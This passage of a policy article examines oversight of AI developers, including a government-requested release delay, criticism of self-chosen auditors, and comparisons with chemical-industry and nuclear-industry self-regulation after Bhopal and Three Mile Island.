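In the clearest recent case of outsiders holding back a model, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of the risk of hacking. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview. Hashim calls this a licensing regime in practice, though one with no defined standard for a safe model. President Trump's order that month had ruled out compulsory licensing, so officials seem to have relied on influence rather than a clear legal power. OpenAI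 waited anyway, and no outside auditor had that kind of influence.

### Stosz's objection

Conrad Stosz used to lead CAISI, the federal testing centre. He told the Associated Press that he objects to companies choosing their own evaluators and criteria instead of asking for more oversight from CAISI, which is equipped to provide it.

Stosz has an interest in the answer, because he now works for the evaluation laboratory Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group drafting best practices for evaluators. His criticism of companies' plans doesn't obviously serve Transluce, which could gain business if they hired more evaluators. But he might reasonably prefer his forum's standards to those written by developers.

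The companies gave general answers to the Associated Press's questions and didn't directly address Stosz's point. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI mentioned the company's recent pause in training and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", the Los Angeles Times reported.

Anthropic's reply is partly right. Under Amodei's proposed law, government agencies, or bodies they license, would test models and audit developers. Google also called for government-overseen audits in its June policy framework. If Congress enacted these proposals, they would address much of Stosz's objection. Until then, the objection applies to the Accord, under which each company chooses its own auditor and the companies write the standards together.

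Giving CAISI more work wouldn't take much authority from developers either, because it tests models under voluntary agreements. It would need a legal right to examine models. Preventing a dangerous release would also require someone in government with the power to act on what CAISI found.

### Industries that policed themselves after a disaster

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves when a disaster made strict regulation likely. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) observes that companies often do this to prevent government rules, or to shape rules they consider inevitable. The American chemical and nuclear industries both did so in the 1980s, with different results.

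In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main association of American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years the programme did not require outside audits and had no explicit penalties for companies that broke the codes.

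Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme worked. They used the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Members of the programme improved more slowly than other chemical companies.

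Companies weren't randomly assigned to the programme, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data didn't capture. But in 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences and also found that membership made pollution worse. In a separate study, they found that membership reduced accidents, possibly because an accident damages a company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI developers behave the same way, self-regulation might reduce embarrassing break-ins but do less about a danger that could mainly harm other people.

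American nuclear operators had a similar fear after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. INPO sent experienced engineers, including some from rival operators, to inspect every plant regularly. It graded the plants and compared them in front of the operators' chief executives. The grades also affected what operators paid for insurance.

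In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had made nuclear plants substantially safer. His title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. But that fear and other operators' criticism weren't always enough to make a plant improve. INPO complained for years about the management of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left.

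The most important difference was that nuclear operators had a regulator that could punish them for the failures their peers had found. They knew that if they ignored INPO, the commission could close their plants. Chemical companies also had a regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, but many of the releases King and Lenox counted were legal, and the agency did not enforce Responsible Care's codes.

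The industries differed in other ways, so two cases can't prove that the regulator explains the results. INPO inspected plants from the start. Most nuclear operators were also local monopolies at the time, so one that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers, which probably makes it harder for them to police one another.

INPO kept its detailed reports on individual plants confidential, so it would fail the question about publication. This suggests that an auditor doesn't always need to publish its findings, as long as somebody with the power to act can learn them. The Accord's auditor will also report privately, but no federal AI regulator can close a laboratory whose board ignores the report. The same report might have more effect in Europe, where the Commission can demand documents from a developer and order it to withdraw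 a model.

If Congress doesn't create such a regulator, companies could give outsiders some power by contract. Clark and Hadfield describe two arrangements clothing retailers made after the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. American retailers, including Gap, set up an alliance that wrote safety standards and inspected factories. European retailers, including H&M, signed an agreement that let outside arbitrators enforce their promises, under a board that included union representatives and was chaired by a United Nations labour official. AI developers could sign a contract that let an arbitrator delay a release after a bad audit, but the White House Accord has no such provision.
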